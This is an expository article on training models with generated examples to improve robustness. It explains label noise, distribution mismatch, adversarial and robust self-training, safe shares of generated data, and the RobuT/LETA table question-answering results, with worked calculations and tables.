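# Training on Model-Generated Examples to Improve Robustness, and the Cost of Noisy Examples on Unaltered Data

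## What it means to train for robustness on generated examples

Training for robustness on generated examples aims to prepare a machine-learning model for inputs that differ from its original training data. A program or a second model produces extra examples, such as reworded questions, arithmetic problems or images. Developers add them to the training set so that the model still answers correctly when someone phrases a question unusually or changes a number. These examples are easy to produce, but some have wrong answers and others don't resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Training on these flawed examples may make the model worse at ordinary inputs it used to handle well.

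In table question answering, a model answers a question using a table. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ROBUT*, had large language models reword such questions to make extra training examples. For the question "How many districts were created in the 1900's?", they give "How many districts were created in the twentieth century?" as an example of a good rewording. One of the mistakes they collected ends "in the nineteenth century" instead. It reads just as smoothly, but it asks about the 1800s, so the right count will usually be different.

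A *perturbation* is a change to an input, such as replacing "the 1900's" with "the twentieth century", that a tester makes to check whether a model still answers correctly. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test questions that the model gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share it gets right on perturbed ones. *Augmentation* means adding new or altered examples to the training set, and the *generator* is the model or program that produces them. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes the purpose of augmentation as exposing the model to more varied inputs. Other methods change the training objective instead, for instance by penalising a model when an input and its perturbed copy lead to different outputs.

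Suppose the table lists seven districts from the 1900s and three from the 1800s. A developer who adds the good rewording to the training set can copy the recorded answer, or label, of 7 from the original question. Copying 7 onto the "nineteenth century" version produces *label noise*, a training example whose recorded answer is wrong for its input. The cause here is *meaning drift*, a change in the question's meaning during rewording. A generated example can also be flawed when its label is correct. "Kindly state the cardinality of the set of districts whose creation fell within the twentieth century" still has the answer 7, but hardly anyone would type it. This problem is *distribution mismatch*, in which a correctly labeled example is unlike the data the model will receive in use.

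Whether a paraphrase is faithful sometimes depends on how the reader interprets the original. "The 1900's" can also mean the decade from 1900 to 1909, and under that reading even the "twentieth century" version is wrong.

### The usual procedure

Training for robustness begins with choosing which perturbations to defend against. For models that write code, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares training on altered characters, altered words, altered sentences and mixtures of these. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) lists 68 text perturbations, from doubled spaces and dropped apostrophes to full paraphrases. Tran counts a perturbation as in scope for robustness testing if it preserves the meaning and a real user could plausibly produce it, which excludes edits that add hidden instructions.

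Next the generator writes the examples. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation using Large Language Models*, distinguish between creating new data from a few demonstrations, labelling existing data, and rewriting existing examples, as with the district question. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, point out that near-copies give a weak training signal, while very free paraphrases may change the question. To discourage both, they train their paraphrase generator with a score. The generator writes a group of candidates for each question, and a candidate scores higher the more it differs from the others in the group, but it scores zero if a judge model decides that it has changed the meaning.

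Each generated example then needs a label. For a faithful paraphrase, the developer copies the original example's label. If the edit was meant to change the answer, a rule may supply the new answer, or a program may calculate it. If neither works, the developer can have a model answer the generated question and use its answer as a *pseudo-label*, a label that comes from a model instead of a person.

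Since any of these routes can fail, many developers check the generated examples. *Filtering* discards examples that fail the check, and *relabelling* keeps the example but replaces its answer with a better one. Ding and colleagues describe Disco, a system in which GPT-3 rewrites phrases and a second model, built for the task, filters the results. For paraphrases, a common check is to have a judge model assess whether the meaning is preserved, but passing this check means little if the paraphrase barely differs from the original. Tran therefore also uses edit distance, which measures how much the wording has changed.

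The surviving examples join the real ones in some *mixing ratio*, the share of real against generated examples in training. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, use equal numbers of each to train models that decide whether a numerical claim is true, given some evidence. Their training objective is the standard one for a yes-or-no task:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]

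Here N is the number of examples in the combined set, y is the recorded label (1 for true, 0 for false) and ŷ is the model's estimated probability that the claim is true. The formula gives every example the same weight regardless of its source, so a wrong label from a generator counts as much as a right one from a person. This is one cause of the accuracy loss explained in the next section.

The last step is to test the model on unaltered and perturbed inputs that it has not trained on. If a claim is in the training set and a reworded copy is in the test set, the model can score well from memory, so Aarnes and Setty keep all variants of a claim on the same side of the split. The perturbed test set also needs reliable labels. If it came from the same generator as the training set, it would contain the same mistakes, and a model that had learned them would be scored as correct for repeating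 them. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by having people write or vet most of the perturbations in their test sets and using language models to generate the training examples.

### Perturbations that keep the answer and perturbations that change it

The "twentieth century" rewording is a *label-preserving* perturbation, because 7 remains the right answer. A *label-changing* perturbation makes a different answer right. The "nineteenth century" version would be a useful training example of this second kind if the developer had recorded the answer 3, but with the wrong label it is harmful.

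Software for testing language models has long separated edits that should leave a prediction unchanged from edits that should change it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) define an invariance test as one that applies a label-preserving change and expects the same prediction. For example, swapping one city for another in a message to an airline should not alter whether the message counts as a complaint. Their directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to the message, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both kinds of edit can be made to the same phrase when it contains a number. Aarnes and Setty turn "fell to 3.5%" into "fell to three point five percent", which leaves a true claim true, and into "fell to thirty-five percent", which makes it false.

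Label-preserving examples teach a model to ignore a feature of the input. Zhao and colleagues noticed that counting questions in one of their source datasets usually start with "how many", so a model can learn to count whenever those words appear. Questions phrased with "the quantity of" weaken that shortcut. Label-changing examples instead teach a model that a small difference in the text can decide the answer. Without them, a fact-checking model rarely sees a plausible claim whose number contradicts the evidence, so it can do well in training by confirming any claim that resembles the evidence.

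Each lesson guards against a different mistake. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and O(x) the true answer. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) considers a perturbed copy x′ of an input x that the model gets right. It calls x′ *fickle* if the model's answer changes although the true answer stays the same (f(x′) ≠ f(x) but O(x′) = O(x)), and *obstinate* if the model's answer stays the same although the true answer changes (f(x′) = f(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x)).

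Training against fickle mistakes alone can produce obstinate ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why for images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and the same reasoning applies to text. Robustness training often assumes that every edit below some size ε leaves the correct answer unchanged. If size is the number of changed characters, turning "the 1900's" into "the 1800's" is a one-character edit that changes the answer, while turning it into "the twentieth century" is a much larger edit that doesn't. Any ε large enough to cover the harmless rewording also covers the change of century, so a model that is robust to all edits up to that size will still answer 7 when asked about the 1800s. With a smaller ε, the model may still fail on the harmless rewording.

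Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that removes the problem is, in general, as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers, so one could classify any new input by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour. Developers therefore have to rely on knowledge of the particular task.

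They also need that knowledge for label-changing edits, since an edit that looks decisive may not change the label. Chen and colleagues give the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which implies that the speaker wants some outdoor activity. That still follows if "great" is replaced with "bad". Similarly, changing the number in a false claim will normally leave it false.

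### Three kinds of generator

*Hand-written rules* are the oldest kind. A rule may swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, replace words from a list of synonyms, or fill the slots of a template. Ribeiro and colleagues fill the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" with every combination of its fillers, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Rules take very little compute to run, and a rule can give the same output every time if its settings don't change, so a developer can trace a bad example to its source.

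Their typical error is to ignore context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, trace this to the way programs use WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion or to push for something, and programs that pool the synonyms for both senses will turn a film review's "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found both grammatical errors and changes of meaning in synonym swaps. Randomly inserting and deleting words also causes distribution mismatch, since these edits shift word usage and disrupt the long-range dependencies a large language model has learned, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

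*Programs that compute the answer* construct the question and its solution together. A program might pick two numbers, write "A farmer fills 14 crates with 23 apples each; how many apples is that?" and multiply. The label is correct as long as the code has no bug and the sentence accurately describes the calculation, which makes the approach attractive for mathematics. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) uses synthesized problems that combine logic with arithmetic as additional training data, and *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) trains models on an arithmetic dataset before training them on word problems. The generated problems tend to be unrealistic. Their sentences follow a few patterns, and their situations can be absurd, such as half a passenger on a bus or a 140-year-old child. A model may learn the patterns but improve little on problems that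 people write.

*Large generative models* produce more varied examples than rules and programs do, but their errors are harder to spot because the output is fluent. Besides the "nineteenth century" error, Zhao and colleagues list three other kinds. In one case, the language model shortened a request for companies' names and stock codes to a request for names only. In another, it changed a question about a singer with "Hey" in a song title into a question about the song "Hey Ya!", which the table did not mention. In the third, it was instructed to reword "How many" but replaced "players" with "athletes". This paraphrase is harmless, but it does not target the weakness that the developer wanted to fix. Image generators can make similar errors, such as drawing the wrong object or drawing the right one in a style that no camera produces.

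In practice the kinds overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues let a language model suggest words for their templates and have a person sort the suggestions. A generative model can also write the story around a sum that a program has worked out.

### Why one test score is not enough

Robust accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the results for the same model can differ considerably. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly in their original form. After the questions are reworded, it still gets 48 of those right, along with 5 it had missed before. Its clean accuracy is 60% and its accuracy on the reworded questions is 53%. Zhao and colleagues also report "robustness accuracy", the share of initially correct answers that stay correct after rewording, which here is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Accuracy fell by 7 points, but 17 answers changed between right and wrong, and Tran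 warns that averages hide this kind of instability. Yu and colleagues include a stricter measure, which tries five paraphrases of each question and counts the question as failed if the model gets any faithful paraphrase wrong.

The ratio can even improve while the model gets worse. Suppose that after augmentation the model answers only 40 of the original questions correctly and still gets 36 of those right when they are reworded. Its ratio has risen from 80% to 90%, but the number of questions it gets right in both forms has fallen from 48 to 36. This decline is visible only in the clean score. Clean accuracy alone is not enough either, because two models that both score 60% on the original questions may differ widely on reworded ones.

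Augmentation can move clean and robust accuracy in opposite directions, as it did for the models of Zhao and colleagues. Whether the augmented model is better overall then depends on what users send. Suppose augmentation lowers a model's clean accuracy by 2 points and raises its robust accuracy by 10. If one input in twenty resembles the perturbed test set and the rest resemble the original data, overall accuracy falls by 1.4 points. The two effects cancel when one input in six resembles the perturbed set, and above that share the augmented model is more accurate.

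## Why added examples can lower accuracy on unaltered data

Label noise and distribution mismatch can lower accuracy on unaltered data. Correct, realistic examples can too, if the model has too little data to learn from them correctly. These problems need different remedies, because filtering out wrong answers doesn't fix stilted wording, and neither filtering nor better wording makes up for missing data.

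### Wrong labels

A hypothetical case shows roughly how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate. Suppose every example of one question type asks about "the twentieth century". The learner must decide whether the phrase means the 1900s, which is correct, or years beginning with 20, which is an easy mistake. It has 100 real examples with correct labels and 900 generated examples. This learner, called a majority learner here, adopts whichever reading fits more of the labels.

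If 10% of the 900 generated labels follow the wrong reading, 810 generated labels and all 100 real ones are right, or 91% of the total. The learner picks the right reading and answers every real question of this type correctly, so the 90 wrong labels don't lower its accuracy on these questions. If 60% of the generated labels are wrong, only 360 generated labels and the 100 real ones are right, or 46% of the total. The learner then picks the wrong reading and fails on every real question of this type, even though the training set still contains the real examples with the right answers.

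Let n_real and n_gen be the numbers of real and generated examples, and q the share of generated labels that are wrong. Right and wrong labels balance when

n_real + (1 − q) n_gen = q n_gen, which gives q = (n_real + n_gen) / (2 n_gen).

Here the threshold is 1,000/1,800, or 55.6%. It falls towards 50% as the developer adds more generated examples. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the threshold is 100%, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones unless every generated label is wrong.

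A developer can also raise the threshold by giving generated examples less weight in the training objective. If each counts w times as much as a real one, w·n_gen replaces n_gen in the formula. With w = 0.25, the 900 generated examples count as 225, and the threshold rises to 325/450, or 72.2%. At 60% wrong labels, the right reading has a weighted count of 190, against 135 for the wrong one. Filtering, which developers have tested on generated reading-comprehension questions, lowers q instead.

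The overall error rate is not very informative unless one also knows where the errors fall. Suppose there are ten question types, each with 100 real and 900 generated examples, and 10% of all generated labels are wrong. If the 900 errors are spread evenly, each type has 90 and they do no harm. If all 900 fall on one type, the learner gets that type entirely wrong, and clean accuracy drops by 10 points if the types are equally common. Errors can also concentrate on a single wrong answer, as the threshold formula assumes. If the 540 wrong labels in the 60% case were instead split evenly among nine wrong answers, each would have 60 labels against 460 for the right one, and a learner that chose the most common label would still be correct.

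Image classifiers have shown a similar tolerance for scattered errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit were then right and about 10 named each wrong digit, yet the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on clean test images. When the researchers skewed the errors towards particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. But to reach 90%, the networks needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. A developer who has only 100 real examples can't count on this tolerance.

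Label errors can also lower accuracy when a large majority of the labels are still correct. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples. Replacing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect, though a loss of up to 1.7 points remained possible. Replacing 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When they instead changed the same 20% to the option that the model most easily confused with the right one, such as labelling questions about logging in as questions about passwords, accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

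A majority learner would have lost nothing in any of these runs. One likely reason for the difference is that real questions differ from one another. A network has to draw a boundary between similar questions, and a cluster of wrong labels on one side can move that boundary. The size of the gap between 3.4 and 7.4 is less certain, since Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition once and used the test items to choose the confusable options. They also didn't test errors concentrated on an arbitrary option. Rolnick and colleagues did, and found confusable labels slightly less harmful than arbitrary ones, so the damage may come from the concentration itself.

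Language models often concentrate their errors in particular kinds of cases. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on labels from language models failed systematically on rare kinds of cases, and that their accuracy levelled off early as the training set grew. If a generator keeps making the same mistake, adding more of its examples will reinforce that mistake.

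### What the majority learner leaves out

Large networks can learn a general rule while memorising individual examples that break it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers, with wrong sums in 5% of the training examples. The trained models reproduced the wrong sums they had seen and still solved new problems almost perfectly. For problems whose wrong answers they had memorised, their intermediate layers still carried traces of the correct sum. The models had learned a working method for addition and stored the wrong sums as exceptions to it. The researchers expect this to fail when a larger share of the training examples is wrong.

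In their experiments, the models learned to add before they memorised the errors. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes the opposite order in other arithmetic models. Those models quickly fitted all their training labels, the wrong ones fastest, and improved on test problems only much later. Stopping training early therefore does not reliably prevent the harm from noisy labels.

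Worked solutions are a more extreme exception. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, 3.2 points lower than after training on correct solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics, and almost no average difference in science, coding and general reasoning. A majority learner given only wrong answers would get everything wrong, but these models already had much of the relevant knowledge, and a long solution also teaches them how to set out and connect steps. Deleting or shuffling the steps lowered accuracy far more than wrong content did. A classifier's training examples contain no such steps, so there is less reason to expect wrong labels to be harmless for classifiers.

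### Correct labels on unrepresentative inputs

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, calculate the cost of distribution mismatch for a learner that estimates an average. Suppose that individual measurements vary around their average with a variance of 1, and that the generated ones come from a population whose average is higher by g. If the learner pools everything, its expected squared error is

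(n_gen / (n_real + n_gen))² g² + 1 / (n_real + n_gen).

The first term is the error from learning about the wrong population, and it grows with the share of generated examples. Adding data reduces the second term, which is the error from having a limited sample.

With 100 real measurements and no generated ones, the error is 0.010. Adding 900 generated measurements with g = 0.2 raises it to 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.001, or about 0.033, more than three times as large. An unlimited supply of generated measurements would raise it to 0.04, the error of a learner that had seen only generated data. Pooling would help in this example only if g were below about 0.105, or roughly a tenth of the spread between individual measurements.

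Weighting also helps here, reducing the error to 0.008 at the best weight. That weight gives the generated set about 20% of the total, although it holds 90% of the examples, so each generated measurement counts about one thirty-seventh as much as a real one. The best weight depends on g, which the developer doesn't know, so Jain and colleagues suggest trying several weights and comparing the results on real data held back from training. They tested this on film reviews, using a second website's reviews as the added data. Without weighting, the error could rise as they added more reviews, but a well-chosen weight gave a lower error than training on either source alone. People wrote the added reviews, so the experiment tests mismatch separately from the other faults of generated text.

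For generated images, the effect on accuracy depends on both the generator and the classifier. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) trained four kinds of generator on the same images as the classifiers, then added their output to the real training set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, three generators clearly improved the weaker classifiers, but the most accurate classifier gained little or lost accuracy with the same generated images. The fourth generator, whose pictures were blurrier, made little difference on average. With the same amount of training, ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotating real photographs, achieved most of the largest gains.

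Kua and Song also derive an upper limit on the classifier's error. One part of it is 2αd/(1 + α), where α is the number of generated images per real one and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to the same event. The factor multiplying d is 1 when α is 1 and 1.8 when α is 9, so the error that mismatch could add rises towards 2d as α grows. Another part falls as the training set grows, but ever more slowly. The actual error may be lower than this limit. The limit also differs from the sufficient conditions that researchers have derived for generated images to help in adversarial training.

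A generator may also leave out some kinds of real input. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that a flexible classifier can then be almost perfect on correctly labelled generated data and almost always wrong on the missing inputs. They deliberately built an image classifier that misclassified 99.25% of real photographs but at most 0.5% of generated pictures. Among models trained in the ordinary way, however, those with fewer errors on generated images also tended to have fewer on real ones. A good score on generated data is therefore some evidence of quality, but it can't replace a test on real, unaltered data.

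### Correct examples and too little data

In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly searches for small changes to the training images that fool the current model, and trains on the altered images with their original labels. The labels stay correct because the changes are too small to alter what a person sees. Accuracy on unaltered images still usually falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that it fell from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories.

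Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that the loss comes from a shortage of data. They doubted two earlier explanations. The first was that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, which they doubted because people easily recognise the altered pictures. The second was that the models were too simple to represent such a classifier, but large networks can fit even random labels.

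Their explanation is easiest to see in a two-coordinate version of an example they give. A learner predicts a number from two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true answer is simply x₁, so the true weights are (1, 0). Across ordinary inputs both features average zero and vary independently, with variance 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. For estimated weights (w₁, w₂), the average squared error on ordinary inputs is

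(w₁ − 1)² + 9w₂².

A mistake in w₂ raises the error nine times as much as an equal mistake in w₁, because x₂ varies more. Among all weights that fit its training examples exactly, the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-norm rule). If its existing examples contain no information about these two features, it sets both weights to 0, and its error is 1.

Now the developer adds one correct example at (1, 1), whose label is 1. To fit it, the two weights must add up to 1, but any split of that total fits the example. The minimum-norm rule splits it equally, giving (0.5, 0.5). The error due to w₁ falls from 1 to 0.25, but the error due to w₂, which was right before, rises from 0 to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. The total error rises from 1 to 2.5.

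The added example does harm because the learner treats the two weights alike, although an error in one affects predictions on real inputs far more than an error in the other. If x₂ had a variance below 3, the same example would reduce the error. A second correct example at (1, −1), also with label 1, would force the weights to (1, 0) and remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that correct examples do no harm in this linear setting if all features matter equally, or if the combined examples determine every weight. A single added example is also safe if it lies along one of the independent directions of the real data, as (1, 0) does here.

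The calculation shows that adding correct examples can lower accuracy in a minimum-norm linear model. Neural networks are not such models, so it does not prove that this happened on CIFAR-10. The gap does shrink with more data, which fits the explanation.

### Robust self-training

If the standard model does well on ordinary inputs, a robust model should give similar predictions on them. Robust self-training, a previously proposed method for improving robustness, uses extra unlabelled inputs to achieve this. The developer first trains a standard model on the labelled data and uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on both sets, in original and perturbed forms. The pseudo-labels keep its predictions on ordinary data close to the standard model's, and the perturbed copies train it to give the same answer after a small change to the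 input.

In the two-coordinate example, this means keeping the requirement that w₁ + w₂ = 1 and choosing the weights whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to those of the standard model, which has weights (0, 0). The learner now minimises w₁² + 9w₂² instead of w₁² + w₂², which gives (0.9, 0.1). The error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, compared with 2.5 for the minimum-norm rule and 1 before the example was added. The unlabelled inputs need no correct answers because they are used only to show that x₂ varies more than x₁.

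The improvement does not depend on these particular numbers. Moving from the standard model to the nearest weights that satisfy the requirement can't increase the distance from the true weights, because the true weights satisfy it too. Distance here is measured by the difference in predictions on unaltered inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models, robust self-training never has a higher error on unaltered inputs than the standard model, and that its error on perturbed inputs is just as low. The proof assumes noise-free labels, perturbations that don't change the correct answer, and unlimited unlabelled data.

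The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled photographs and tested models against pixel changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Robust accuracy here is the share of images a model still classified correctly after a 20-step search for a damaging change.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
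| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Standard self-training, same extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |

Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training and added 12.7 points of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still below that of standard training, so the guarantee for linear models did not carry over in full. The extra photographs alone don't explain the gain in clean accuracy, because a method that used them without pseudo-labels, only to make predictions consistent under perturbation, had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

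For rotations and shifts, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. The added photographs in all these experiments were real. Generated photographs would reintroduce the risk of mismatch, and the pseudo-labels are only as accurate as the standard model that assigns them.

### How large the generated share can be

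Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, suggest 20% as a simple limit on the share of generated data. They used four language models from the publicly available Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on real examples of a task and had it generate new examples, which they did not filter. They then fine-tuned the model again on mixtures of real and generated examples, with the generated share ranging from 0 to 50%. The tasks were commonsense questions, school mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension and programming.

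They report that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% generated data. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which they used for most of the experiments, this is true if the change is measured in percentage points. Scores fell by 0.9 to 1.3 points with 20% generated data, by 3.1 to 4.8 with 30%, and by 7.9 to 9.9 with 50%. As a percentage of the baseline score, some of the losses at 20% were larger than 3%. The mathematics score fell by 5.4%, from 24.1% to 22.8%, and the programming score fell by 6.9%.

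The same ambiguity affects the conclusion that larger models tolerate generated data better. At a 30% share of generated data, the smallest model lost 38% of its baseline score in mathematics and the largest only 16%, but in percentage points the smallest lost the least, 3.1 compared with 4.5 for the largest. The researchers tested the other three sizes only on selected combinations, mostly in mathematics. The exact position of the limit is also doubtful because some of their figures conflict. The formula they fitted for the safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the same passage puts that model's limit at about 27%. They also list the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics at a 30% share as 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another.

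The design also combines several causes of harm. A model that solves 24.1% of test problems has probably written many wrong solutions, so the effects of wrong labels and mismatch can't be separated. Raising the share of generated examples also lowers the share of real ones, which may cause some of the loss. The study did not measure accuracy on perturbed inputs, so it can't show whether any loss of clean accuracy came with a gain in robustness.

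Other experiments found very different limits on the useful share of generated data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch. When the data budget was large, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased web text reached the same loss, a measure of prediction error, five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A one-third share of newly written textbook-style text also helped once the budget was large enough, but a two-thirds share was worse than none. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of generated data was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion.

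The useful range of generated-to-real ratios was far higher in a much narrower task, counting the branches of canola plants in images. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) reports the lowest error with seven generated images per real one, a generated share of 87.5%. Most ratios up to about 22 to 1 gave lower error than training on real images alone, and ratios beyond that gave higher error.

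## Reworded questions and altered tables in table question answering

Zhao and colleagues measured the gain and the loss from training on model-written examples in the same models. They built RobuT, a benchmark of altered tables and reworded questions, and LETA, a method that prompts a language model to write similar alterations for training. They generated the examples with GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code. OpenAI has long since replaced both with stronger models, so this is an early result. They also trained only small models, with fewer than a billion parameters.

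### What RobuT changes

RobuT starts from held-out questions in three existing collections. The training experiments use one of these, WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia tables that often require counting or comparing. There are ten types of perturbation, all meant to preserve the answer:

- *Headers.* A column name gives way to a synonym ("runner-up" becomes "second place") or an abbreviation.
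- *Table content.* The rows or the columns appear in a new order. A column such as "Score" is split into "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score". A column disappears if the reader can work it out from another, as with "Ranking" and "Total Points". Or the table gains a related column from elsewhere.
- *Question wording.* Either single words or the structure of the sentence change.
- *Mixtures.* Two or three changes from different levels apply at once.

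A program did the shuffling, while annotators wrote or approved the other basic changes. For the questions, they used a small table model to look for rewordings that changed its answer. This makes the test harder than everyday use, because most people don't choose their words to fool a model.

Even shuffling a table can change the answer to a question, so Zhao and colleagues left out questions such as "what is the last region listed on the table?" *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) gives less obvious cases. When rows are sorted by year, or the last column summarises the others, reordering them can disrupt the structure a model relies on.

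The training experiments used the models TAPAS, which selects cells and an operation such as counting, and TAPEX, which reads the table as text and writes out an answer. Before any augmentation, word-level rewording lowered the accuracy of TAPAS from 45.6% to 38.6% on the same questions, and mixed perturbations lowered it from 44.5% to 32.0%. GPT-3, tested on 200 questions of each type, was chosen as a generator because its accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 40.3% on word-level rewordings. TAPEX was more accurate on the reworded questions, answering 49.2% correctly.

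### Two ways to write the training examples

LETA uses a separate prompt for each type of change. The prompt for renaming columns gives GPT-3 ten demonstrations drawn at random from the annotators' changes. Each shows a header, the first two rows and the altered header. One demonstration explains that the table lists soccer results, so "Venue" can become "stadium". For split and removed columns, the prompt contains eight demonstrations with explanations. To add columns, LETA uses a search program to find three related tables, and Codex then picks one or two columns from them.

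For the questions, Zhao and colleagues sorted the annotators' rewordings by the part that had changed. Some changed the phrase that signals an operation, such as "How many". Others changed the words that refer to a column or a cell, or turned the question into a request ("Please provide me with the date when..."). Each category has five to eight demonstrations, some of which teach GPT-3 to answer "None" when a question contains no phrase of the right kind. The researchers ran the generation three times for variety, and they do not describe checking the results before training.

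They compared LETA with RTA, a baseline that alters headers and table content by rule. To reword questions, RTA uses BERT-Attack, a program that swaps words for substitutes suggested by BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The comparison is therefore between LETA's large model and rules for the tables, and a small model for the questions. Both methods use a program to shuffle rows and columns.

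Some of LETA's lead over RTA on perturbed inputs may also come from the source of its demonstrations and categories. These came from the same human-written changes that RobuT uses as its test, so LETA's training examples probably resembled the test more closely than RTA's did.

### Gains and losses

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the original WTQ training data alone, and again with examples from RTA or LETA added. Each score is the percentage of the model's answers that exactly match the recorded answer.

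| Test set | TAPAS | TAPAS + RTA | TAPAS + LETA | TAPEX | TAPEX + RTA | TAPEX + LETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 48.3 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Header synonyms | 38.5 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
| Header abbreviations | 35.1 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| Shuffled rows | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Shuffled columns | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
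| Split column | 42.5 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Removed column | 45.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| Added column | 47.1 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| Word-level rewording | 38.6 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 49.2 | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| Sentence-level rewording | 41.1 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Mixed | 32.0 | 33.1 | 35.2 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 42.3 |

LETA lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points for TAPAS and 2.0 for TAPEX, while RTA lowered it by 3.0 and 3.7. LETA recovered 4.5 of the 7.0 points that TAPAS had lost to word-level rewording. It recovered a much smaller share of the loss from mixed perturbations, 3.2 of 12.5 points for TAPAS and 2.8 of 12.5 for TAPEX.

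If users' perturbed inputs resemble the mixed set, TAPAS with LETA becomes the more accurate model overall once those inputs exceed 36% of the total. With RTA, the threshold is 73%. For word-level rewording, the thresholds are 29% with LETA and 56% with RTA.

LETA and RTA are within 0.2 points of each other on shuffled rows and columns, where both use a program. LETA leads by 0.2 to 2.2 points on the other perturbed sets. Its lead is clear on sentence-level rewording, where LETA improved TAPAS by 2.5 points and RTA improved it by 0.6. This would be expected if swapping single words teaches a model little about new sentence structures.

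### Quality, cost and four kinds of error

Two evaluators rated 100 LETA examples and 100 human-written ones of each type on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues also estimated what the examples cost.

| Change | Human-written, rated 4 or more | LETA, rated 4 or more | Human cost per 100 | LETA cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header synonyms | 95.5% | 90.0% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Header abbreviations | 90.5% | 82.5% | $60 | $1.50 |
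| Split column | 90.0% | 63.5% | $100 | $6.00 |
| Removed column | 91.5% | 69.0% | $60 | $6.00 |
| Added column | 92.0% | 70.0% | $30 | $8.50 |
| Word-level rewording | 96.0% | 90.0% | $80 | $1.50 |
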